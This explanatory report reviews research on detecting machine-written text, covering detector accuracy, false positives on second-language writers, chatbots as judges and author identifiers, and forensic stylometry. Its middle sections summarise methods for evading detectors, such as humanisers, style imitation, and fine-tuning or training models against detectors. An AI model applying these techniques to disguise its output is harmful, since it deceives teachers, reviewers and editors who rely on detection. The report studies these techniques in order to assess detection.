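| Passages | Average length | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
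|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% |

OriginalityAI did not score some passages shorter than 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Their highest miss rates for machine-written passages were both on news, 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, but these seem to be based on only nine passages, so Pangram's 22% would be two misses.

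The figures in the second table make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre using the same passages on which they measured the errors. Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novel excerpts, and a teacher could not know these values in advance. With a single cut-off of 0.5 throughout, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of machine passages, depending on which model wrote them. OriginalityAI missed between 2.7% and 37.3%. The fourth detector, a free program called RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages.

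Other tests with clearly human or clearly machine texts had similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine texts. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written and OriginalityAI flagged 19, but all three did much worse when a model imitated a particular author's style.

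Detectors agree less on real-world text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero scored 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 500 that Pangram had labelled human. GPTZero called 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second wholly or partly machine-written. Nobody knows which detector was right. Newspapers may publish many articles that a person and a model wrote together, which test collections often leave out.

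### Writers working in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors, on average, wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. They attributed the errors to the common words and simple sentences that people tend to use in a second language, which are easy for a language model to predict.

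This finding applies to the detectors of early 2023, and the best current ones seem to have overcome the problem. Desai and colleagues measured false positives on 9,687 human texts in English, apparently including 657 essays by English learners. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the texts, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, flagged one. Desai and colleagues give no separate figure for the learners, and even with no errors on 657 essays, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. They did not test GPTZero, OriginalityAI or the free tools a teacher might find online.

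People writing in a second language may also be increasingly at risk of being flagged for light editing, because they have more reason than others to ask a model to correct their grammar. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of lightly edited texts and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%.

### General-purpose models as detectors

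Until recently, chatbots were poor at judging whether a machine had written a text. Desai and colleagues showed in December 2026 that this had changed. They combined 24 public datasets of essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and other writing, and ran ten language models on all of them. They then removed every document for which any model had failed to give an answer, which left 36,427. Each model received one document at a time, without web access, and estimated what share of its wording and of its ideas came from a machine. They counted a share of one half or more as a verdict of "machine". The table shows the verdicts on wording.

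| Judge | Human texts in English wrongly flagged | Fully machine texts caught | Human ideas in a model's wording caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.7% | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |

Reliability depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek wrongly labeled about 208 of the 9,687 human texts as machine-written, compared with about ten for Claude Opus 5.5 and one for Gemini 4 Carbon. A teacher who pastes an essay into whatever chatbot is free may get a much less reliable verdict than the best results suggest.

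In the last column, which includes human texts that a model rewrote or merely polished, even the best models missed nearly one in five. Some of these misses are debatable because the researchers counted even the lightest edits as machine wording. But the models' judgments also differed far more here than on purely human or purely machine text. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, detected only 38.5%.

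Desai and colleagues also tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents to see how the ability had developed. GPT-4o (2024) was right about both wording and ideas 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 91%. Accuracy correlated strongly with models' general ability (0.94), so future models will probably be better judges, though they may also write text that is harder to recognise.

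Some of these public datasets may have been in the models' training data. To check, the researchers tested two of the models on 200 stories, by people or models, written after those two models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after every tested model's release, five models gave the same verdict as Pangram for 79 to 98% of the articles, but nobody knew whether a person or a model had written each one.

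Bradley Emi, a co-author, works for Pangram, which gave the researchers credits for its software. The main result, that customers could get similar accuracy from a general-purpose model, hardly helps Pangram. The connection matters more where the study treats Pangram's verdicts as the standard, as it does for the news articles.

### Naming the laboratory and the person

The same study asked models which company's model had written a text. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35.1% of the others. It almost never identified the exact version of a recent model.

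The judges' explanations described each company's models fairly consistently. According to them, GPT hedges and points out gaps in the evidence, Claude treats opposing views charitably and puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini piles up adjectives and invents named sources in news articles. But other developers' models can share these habits. Three of the judges attributed almost all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only about half the time.

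Models could also name human authors. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, had access to them. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them without a list of candidates. It seems to recognise people whose writing it saw in training. On Reddit, it named the right author for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same part of the site over the past year, but for only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It would therefore be of little use for judging a 17-year-old's essay, since most students have published almost nothing.

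A model's answer is more informative for a well-known writer, but it is not proof, because the model can also name a real person as the author of machine-written text. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, giving it only a username and the part of the site, and then asked it who had written them. Among the 166 users whom Opus 5.5 knew well and had identified from their real comments, it named the imitated user at least once for 74.

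### Twenty-five words of German

The documents in the main test by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, and most were in English. Laubrock (2026) ran a much harder test in *Represented but misread*. Students in a German psychology course wrote short chat messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages on the same topics. For some of these, Laubrock gave the models a student's other messages as style samples, then had them revise their output using students' comments on what still sounded like AI. The test used 61 human and 239 machine messages, each cut off after 25 words.

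In a pilot study, four commercial models judged these messages with five versions of the instructions. None identified more than 16% of the machine-written messages. Of the two models that had written them, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

People did much better in a separate experiment, which Laubrock has not yet published in full. Participants' ratings would put a randomly chosen machine message higher than a randomly chosen human one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy on single messages could differ from 82%, because a reader can rank messages well and still set the cut-off in the wrong place.

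The models' low scores were also partly a cut-off problem. When Laubrock ranked the messages by Claude Opus 4.6's reported confidence, the machine message ranked higher in 69 to 90% of human-machine pairs, depending on the instructions. The model's confidence evidently reflected some difference between the messages, although it answered "human" almost every time. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence tended to rank the messages the wrong way round, with the machine message higher in only 20 to 34% of pairs.

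The four models date from early 2026, before the strongest ones that Desai and colleagues tested, but age cannot be the whole explanation. On the 860-document sample in the December study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right about wording 81 to 85% of the time. The messages were harder to judge, because of their length, language, style matching or all of these. The detector EditLens ranked only 57% of pairs correctly on the messages, compared with 99% on German textbook summaries. Nobody appears to have tried the newest models on the messages, which Laubrock cannot share because the students have not yet been asked to agree to publication.

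A simple classifier that Laubrock trained on the words of some messages ranked the others about as well as the human participants did. The paper's main experiments looked for similar evidence inside six small open models. Classifiers applied to the models' internal activity separated human from machine messages fairly well, but the models' own answers were often at or below chance. Several models treated long words and nouns as signs of machine writing, although the machine messages in this collection used more verbs. Laubrock also trained one model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. This improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made it tend to rate human chat messages as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

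### Is the explanation the reason?

A general-purpose model writes the explanation of its verdict token by token, like any other text, and the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

One way to check whether an explanation reflects what decided a verdict is to remove the feature it cites and ask again. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text was older than language models because of a date in it. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. The strongest models changed at most four verdicts on wording and four on ideas, no more than when they judged the same unchanged text twice. The date evidently did not decide most of these verdicts, even if an explanation cited it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, changed 22 verdicts on wording.

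Models also agree on verdicts more than on reasons. On about 2,850 documents, pairs of strong models reached the same verdict on wording 96 to 97% of the time. Their overlap on which evidence had been decisive was only 0.63 to 0.68, where 1 is complete agreement. Two honest judges can reach the same answer from different evidence, but one would also expect this pattern if models settle on a verdict and then choose from several plausible reasons.

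Some evidence suggests that models judge more accurately when they explain their reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on who had supplied the ideas rose from 85% with a bare question to 97% with detailed instructions that included definitions and asked for evidence before the verdict. Its accuracy on wording rose only from 88.3% to 89.8%. Explaining may therefore help much more with judging ideas than with judging wording, although the researchers changed several things in the instructions at once.

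A teacher can check whether a phrase quoted in a language model's explanation is really in the essay and whether the student often writes that way. The explanation is therefore useful as a list of things to check, even if it doesn't show why the model answered as it did.

### What a model's confidence is worth

Older models could be wrong with high confidence. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, gave three models 25 human texts on computing from before 2020. GPT-4 Turbo called 22 of them machine-written, with a stated confidence of 85 to 95% each time. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 18 correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 17 correctly. Both were slightly more confident on average when they were wrong than when they were right (83% against 79% for Claude, 88% against 84% for Gemini). With so few texts the difference may be due to chance, but a teacher could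 not have used the models' stated confidence to find the mistakes.

For the newest models, the encouraging results on confidence come from naming human authors. On that task, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence only 0.3% of the time. To test whether models could tell human from machine writing, Desai and colleagues asked them what share of a text a machine had produced, which does not measure confidence. A model that answers 0.6 may be quite sure that a machine wrote 60% of the text, or unsure whether a machine wrote any of it.

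A model's answer can also depend on what the user says about the base rate. Laubrock told the small open models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from a machine. Moving from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so the odds implied by a model's answer should become 16 times higher. Base models adjusted by less than this, and most post-trained models by more. If larger models also adjust too much, a teacher who mentions that half the class has been cheating may get an answer that gives this suspicion too much weight.

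## What happens when text is rewritten or models are trained to avoid tells

Detectors make few mistakes on text that comes straight from a model, but someone who wants to hide a model's involvement can rewrite the text, by hand or with another program. They can also use a model that writes differently because it is imitating somebody or because its developers trained it to. Both methods can defeat good detectors, although the results vary greatly between tools and kinds of text. Far fewer studies have tested human readers.

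### Paraphrasing

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues showed that their paraphrasing model, DIPPER, could lower the detection rates of the software then available. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested DIPPER again, along with paraphrasing by GPT-4o mini, on comments that three models had written in the style of Reddit users. The table shows how often each detector rated a random machine comment as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one, where 50% is guessing.

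| Machine comments | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71% | 79% | 98% |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 81% | 83% | 89% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 59% | 68% | 99% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which measure how predictable a text is, detected DIPPER's rewrites more easily than the originals. StyleDetect compares the style of a comment with 100 known examples of the models' output. It lost some accuracy on DIPPER's paraphrases and none on GPT-4o mini's. The examples gave it an advantage, but a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style scored only 72% and 75% on the two kinds of paraphrase.

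A model that paraphrases a text also adds its own habits. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar result, in which light rewriting by a small model made machine text easier to detect. Heavier rewriting helped the text evade detection, lowering the detection rate of the most vulnerable detector from 99.5% to 67.5%. The researchers used the same 200 human texts throughout, so the rewriting could not affect the false positive rate.

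The same rewrite can also make one detector less accurate and another more accurate. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) took passages by US government agencies, had models rewrite them in an exaggerated machine style, then ran the results through an open-source humaniser. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, ranked 94% of human-machine pairs correctly before humanising and 86% after. Binoculars improved from 54% to 65% and Fast-DetectGPT from 57% to 69%. Jev was still the best of the five detectors, but at its default cut-off it misclassified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

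Paraphrasing alone therefore does not reliably hide machine-written text. Russell and colleagues' panel of experienced readers also caught paraphrased articles about as often as unchanged ones.

### Commercial humanisers

Many companies sell humanising tools. *Triospect* (2026) lists 16, and public leaderboards rank them monthly by how well they get past detectors. Two research groups tested the same commercial tool and got very different results.

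| Texts | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught before humanising | Machine texts caught after humanising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | Pangram | 0% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| Scientific abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| Peer reviews | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 44.6% |
| Peer reviews | GPTZero | 1% | 96.7% | 86.7% |

Karr and colleagues used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which were certainly written by humans, and had Gemini 3 Flash polish them or write new ones from the papers. Saha and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write reviews of conference papers.

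Part of the difference comes from the labels. Pangram labelled another 48.2% of the humanised reviews "Mixed", so it classified only 7.2% as fully human. The "Mixed" label would not have helped much with the abstracts. On a second set, from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's average score after humanising was 0.03 to 0.04 out of 1, meaning it classified nearly all of the text as human.

The reviews were also longer, at about 350 words compared with about 230 for the humanised abstracts, and came from older models, and the two studies used different versions of Pangram. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which of them mattered. Open-source detectors did worst. The three that Saha and colleagues tested caught between 51% and 100% of the machine reviews before humanising and none afterwards.

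Humanising can also harm honest writers. Some conferences allow reviewers to polish their own reviews with a model. GPTZero labelled 3% of such polished reviews "AI" before humanising and 65.6% after, while Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. A reviewer who humanised a permitted edit could therefore be about 20 times as likely to be falsely accused if the conference used GPTZero.

### Whether the facts survive

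A rewrite is of little use if it changes what the text says. Karr and colleagues did not measure whether their humanised abstracts kept their meaning. Rivera Soto and colleagues checked their paraphrases with a program that compares overall meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, DIPPER's paraphrases scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini's scored 0.93. Because the program compares overall meaning, a paraphrase could score high and still contain a wrong number.

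Wang, Zhu and Chen looked for errors of this kind in rewrites that 11 commercial humanisers produced from 33 machine-written texts, such as application essays, business emails and news articles. A program checked whether numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages had survived. Twenty of the texts contained at least one of these details, and each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35 to 65% of those texts.

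The tools preserved passages in quotation marks least often, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word. Nine of the 15 were things like sample phrases for a cover letter rather than real quotations, so rewording them did not necessarily make the text false. Even without counting quotations, the tools altered at least one number or name in 11 to 58% of texts.

These figures are rough. With 20 texts per tool, a rate of 65% is compatible with anything from 43% to 82%, and only AI systems checked the program's accuracy. The program also missed some errors. One humaniser changed the advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" to taking it easy the day before, and the program counted this as unchanged because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

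There is only weak evidence that the tools that evade detectors best do the most damage to the text. The tool that did best against seven commercial detectors, with an average "human" score of 96%, altered details in 65% of texts, while the one that did worst, with an average score of 13%, altered them in 55%.

A teacher can confirm a wrong figure or a garbled quotation by checking the source, without judging the style. Such errors would be stronger evidence of humanising if anyone had measured how often students make them unaided.

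### Light editing

There is little measured evidence about how well editing machine text by hand disguises it. In 2026 a journalist at the news site Indicator found that small changes to short passages could reverse Pangram's verdict. The journalist also got Pangram to call 86% of 588 machine-written samples human, but those samples were designed to exploit a weakness in the software, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary essays. Overall, the journalist was fairly impressed by how well Pangram resisted attack.

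Editing also affects the detector scores of human-written text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared academic papers before and after human copy-editing and found that heavier editing changed the scores more for most of the detectors that reacted to editing. Some detectors had already flagged more than 99% of the unedited papers, so the change made no practical difference to their verdicts.

How often detectors flag human text that a model has lightly polished depends heavily on the detector and its cut-off. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had Llama 2, a model from 2023, make extremely minor edits to human texts. ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the edited texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested four research detectors on extremely minor edits from the same collection, with cut-offs set to flag only 0.1% of human texts. These detectors flagged between 1.5% and 7.8% of the edited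 texts. A school that wants to permit light polishing could therefore choose a strict cut-off, but the detector would then miss more machine-written text.

Saha and colleagues found that models asked only to improve a review's grammar and clarity sometimes added new content, especially if they could also see the paper under review. Pangram was more likely to flag those reviews. A reviewer could therefore sincerely believe they had used a model only for grammar and still submit arguments that the model had added.

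### Imitating a particular writer

A model that imitates a writer's style can avoid some tells without later rewriting. For a test of this published in July 2026, Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Nearly all the passages date from before 2022, so they must be free of machine text.

For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received the five passages and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote about the same subject again from a short, plain request that did not mention style. This produced 297 passages of each kind. The researchers removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on formatting.

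| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0%) |
| Imitated style, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
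| Imitated scientific writing, missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Each model wrote about the same subject with and without imitation, so subject matter differs little between the two conditions. Most of the texts that Pangram and GPTZero missed were scientific writing. Researchers follow strict conventions, which may leave a model that imitates their writing less room to show its own habits, but Epoch AI did not test this explanation.

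The finer divisions are less reliable because each contains few passages. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing, or 48%, but the true rate could be from about 32% to 65%. It missed 4 of Claude's 33, which is compatible with a true rate of 5% to 27%. Even so, the models probably do differ here.

The human passages also provide limited evidence about false positives. With no errors in 495 independent passages, the true false positive rate would probably be below about 0.6%. But if a detector tends to flag either all or none of a writer's passages, the test is closer to 99 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as about 3%. The results also may not carry over to students, because all the human passages are by published writers, whose work the models may have seen in training.

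Epoch AI counted Pangram's and GPTZero's "Mixed" verdicts as misses, because a model had written the whole passage. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitated text from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

Imitation mainly makes a "human" verdict less reliable. Suppose a journal receives 200 abstracts, half by people and half by models imitating scientists, and Pangram performs as it did in this test. It would call all 100 human abstracts human, but also 25 of the machine ones, so one in five of its "human" verdicts would be wrong. If the models had been given plain requests instead, almost none would be wrong. A "machine" verdict loses much less reliability, because imitation doesn't make detectors flag more human writing.

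### A large study with a weak design

*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) reports a much larger drop, from a study with more texts but fewer comparisons. Gemini rewrote 991 machine-written answers to everyday questions, each in the style of one of 55 named authors, using an excerpt from that author's work as a guide. The median score on QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%. The probability of so large a drop arising by chance was less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

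That figure rules out luck, but it doesn't show that imitating an author's style caused the result. Ameen and colleagues had no comparison group in which Gemini rewrote the answers without an author to imitate, so any rewriting might have had the same effect. The median answer also grew from 92 words to 428, and most rewrites turned the answer into an essay. Nobody measured whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

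Some rewrites also copied from the excerpt. In 115 of them, more than a fifth of the five-word sequences came from the author's own text, and these rewrites scored 1.5% on average. Those low detector scores may be partly correct, since some of the wording was human. But rewrites with less than 5% copying averaged 15.2%, still far below the original average of 67.9%, so copying probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

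The study also lacks a false positive rate, because the researchers never ran the detector on ordinary human writing. Average scores stayed above 50% for rewrites in the style of six authors, including the journalist Fareed Zakaria and the physicist Brian Greene, who mostly write explanatory prose. All rewrites in the style of some more personal writers scored 0%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may treat explanatory prose as machine-like whoever wrote it. They could have checked this by running the detector on the original excerpts.

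They acknowledge most of these problems, and also that they changed the instructions to Gemini during the study and did not record which version they used. Epoch AI used fewer passages, but it had human texts, a comparison without imitation and three detectors, so its figure of 10 to 18% is a much better guide to what imitation does.

### Models trained on an author's books

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected texts, instead of just showing it a few samples. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. Each version then wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in its author's style. For comparison, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes wrote excerpts in the styles of 50 authors,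 including these 30, from instructions and samples alone.

Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that had only received instructions and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second. Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts. These results fit the evidence that models acquire much of their machine style during post-training, since further training on one author's prose could replace it.

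The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine excerpt. The percentages in the middle column are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Model with instructions only | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
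| Expert readers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The experts' preference reversed after fine-tuning, while general readers had already liked the machine's writing at least as much as human writing. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the more machine-like Pangram rated it, but this link was much weaker afterwards. Clichés explained 16.4% of the link before fine-tuning and almost none after, so the fine-tuned models had apparently stopped producing the clichés that both the experts and Pangram were responding to.

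But nobody asked these readers which excerpt a machine had written. The human excerpts were also imitations, written by people given the same task as the models, so the experts were not choosing between a machine and the real author.

The closest thing to evidence about how readers judge where a text came from is a set of interviews. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, spoke to 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred machine text. Many said that they could no longer confidently distinguish good machine writing from human writing. The interviews measured the writers' confidence rather than their ability to tell the two apart, and learning what they had preferred was likely to lower that confidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention reporting in *The New Yorker* in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations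 from human writing.

Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of only $81 per author. Fine-tuning requires a large body of work by one person, so it matters more for publishers than for teachers, whose students have rarely written that much.

### Models trained against detectors

Developers can also train a model to write text that detectors classify as human. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models to prefer the human version of a news article or scientific abstract to their own. It then tested detectors on equal numbers of human and machine texts, using a score on which 1 is perfect and giving every text the same label earns 0.33. On news articles by the larger model, Llama 3.1, Binoculars' score fell from 0.99 before this training to 0.33 after it. The score of another detector, trained on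 the original model's articles, fell from 1.00 to 0.52.

RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, did better. When set to flag 1% of human articles, it caught 93% of the original model's articles and 62% of the retrained model's. But it caught only 32% of the articles from a version trained on examples chosen to reduce particular differences in style.

Pedrotti and colleagues also tested human readers, which is rare in this research. English speakers saw pairs of articles and picked the one they thought was machine-written. Most scored between 40% and 60% both before and after the training. Articles by Llama became slightly easier to recognise, and those by the other model, Gemma 2, became harder. The training made the articles harder for software to detect but made little difference to ordinary readers, who were already close to guessing. Nobody tested experienced readers,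 who might have noticed new habits or no longer found the old ones.

Although the retrained models had moved away from what the detectors recognised, their style was hardly any closer to human writing. Pedrotti and colleagues measured many features of grammar and vocabulary at once and calculated how much of the variation separated human from machine articles. The share was 76.3% for the original models, 76.4% after the training, and 71.4% after the more targeted version.

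*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to evade unseen detectors. The team trained a model to lower a stand-in detector's confidence, and the model succeeded mainly by simplifying its language. Simple prose may get past software but still seem odd to a teacher whose student normally writes long sentences.

A model can also overcorrect. Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, trained three models to turn machine text into human-sounding text and compared the results with the human originals. The largest, Mistral-7B, used more than twice as many contractions as people did and repeated words much more. It also used more commas than the machine text, which already had more than the human text. A smaller model matched people closely on most of the same measures. The comparison exaggerates some differences because the models that produced the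 machine text were told to avoid contractions. Paneru also did not test the results on detectors or readers. But overcorrection could be a useful clue, as it was when Russell and colleagues' panel noticed how often humanised articles used titles such as "Dr."

### One text or many

Rivera Soto and colleagues found that style was the hardest trace to remove. Training models to evade Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's ranking accuracy on the models' comments from 65% to 35%, but lowered StyleDetect's only from 97% to 96%. Training against StyleDetect did not lower its accuracy further. The researchers argue that people write too differently from one another for there to be a single "human" style that a model can aim for.

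They then built a paraphraser that imitates one particular person while also avoiding detection. On single comments it evaded every detector they tried, and the evidence came back only when they averaged a detector's scores over many comments from the same source. The reason is statistical. If machine text scores slightly higher than human text on average, by d standard deviations, the difference for an average of N texts is

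d × √N

With a d of 0.2, a detector could judge a single text correctly only about 54% of the time. Averaging over 25 texts would raise that to about 69%, and averaging over 100 would raise it to about 84%.

Models trained only against Fast-DetectGPT could be detected from five comments. The imitating paraphraser, trained on Reddit comments, resisted detection on Reddit with up to 50 comments, but five texts were enough to detect it on blogs. Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore recommend judging a student or an account by several texts, which schools and websites often have.

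Averaging is risky because the calculation assumes that errors on different texts are independent. If an honest student's writing resembles machine text, it will probably do so in every essay, and averaging would then increase the detector's confidence in the same mistake. The calculation also assumes that a model wrote all or most of the texts. A student who used a model for only one of ten essays would be harder to catch by averaging them.

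### How detectors catch up

Developers of detectors can respond to a new disguise by retraining their software on examples of it. In *MASH* (2026), researchers built a rewriting system that evaded several detectors, then retrained one of the detectors on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 rewritten ones. In most subject areas, rewritten texts almost never got past the retrained detector, but it became less accurate on ordinary machine text. Developers can avoid some of this loss by training on both ordinary and rewritten machine text, but they have to collect more examples for every new disguise.

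The gains from retraining detectors also don't last. Pedrotti and colleagues found RADAR the most robust of the detectors they tested, but Wang, Zhu and Chen found that it ranked only 72% of the government agencies' texts correctly against machine versions, and 65% after humanising.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg explain why detectors tend to lag behind. A detector is fixed between updates, and anyone can submit a text and keep revising it until the verdict is "human". The company that runs the detector does not know who wrote the submitted texts, so it cannot simply learn from the detector's mistakes. When Ren and colleagues developed a way of rewriting abstracts specifically to evade Pangram, its detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They report that the rewrites generally preserved the content.

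One proposed solution is a detector that adjusts to the texts it is judging. It takes a collection of texts known to be human and a batch of new texts of unknown origin, then learns to label as many of the new texts as possible as machine-written while still recognising all the known human ones. New human texts should pass because they resemble the known ones. Machine texts, even disguised ones, tend to share features that the known human texts lack. This method caught 93% of the rewritten abstracts that Pangram mostly missed.

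The method needs a large batch of texts, so it would be of little use for a single disputed essay. In a class where every student followed the same template from the teacher, it might also count the shared template as a sign of machine writing. And it needs human texts from the same period as the batch. Ren and colleagues found that an older method for estimating the amount of machine text, when trained on abstracts from 2010, attributed 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020 to models. The true share was close to zero, but human writing had changed over the decade.

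Well-known tells lose value because people who want to hide machine text can read the same lists of tells as teachers. Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of machine essays and 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. If three-quarters of the students who use models learn to delete it, it remains in 10% of machine essays and the ratio falls to 2. If half of the honest students who would have used it also avoid it for fear of suspicion, the ratio rises to 4. But the phrase now mainly identifies students who haven't heard about it, and its absence is almost no evidence either way.

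Detector companies can slow evasion by not revealing which features their software relies on, though people can still find weaknesses by trial and error. This secrecy also prevents students accused of using AI from showing that those features are normal in their own writing.

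## Forensic stylometry and how it has been tested

Readers and detectors mostly judge whether a machine wrote a text, while forensic linguists have usually judged whether a particular person wrote it, for example when a murderer sends messages from the victim's phone. Researchers have tested the linguists' methods on thousands of pairs of texts, but humans wrote nearly all of them, and the usual calculation leaves out the possibility that a machine wrote the disputed text.

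### From a questioned text to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the police suspect a man of sending an anonymous threatening email. The analyst collects that email, emails the suspect certainly wrote, and emails by other people who could plausibly have written the threat, known as the relevant population. The analyst then states two hypotheses, one that the suspect wrote the threat and the other that someone else in that population did.

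Next, the analyst removes whatever could make two texts look alike for reasons other than shared authorship. If the threat and the suspect's emails mention the same employer, a program that counts words will find them similar whoever wrote the threat. Even a four-character sequence can reflect a text's topic. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" but also in "grief therapy". Their method, LambdaG, therefore replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their grammatical categories. For example, "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N" (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026, *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*).

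The program then measures features of style, commonly function words (grammatical words such as "of" and "but"), short sequences of characters or words, and punctuation. People choose these largely without thinking, so they are hard to disguise, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do. Some features are specific to a language. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese blogs, counted which characters came before a comma, because Japanese has no strict rule for placing commas.

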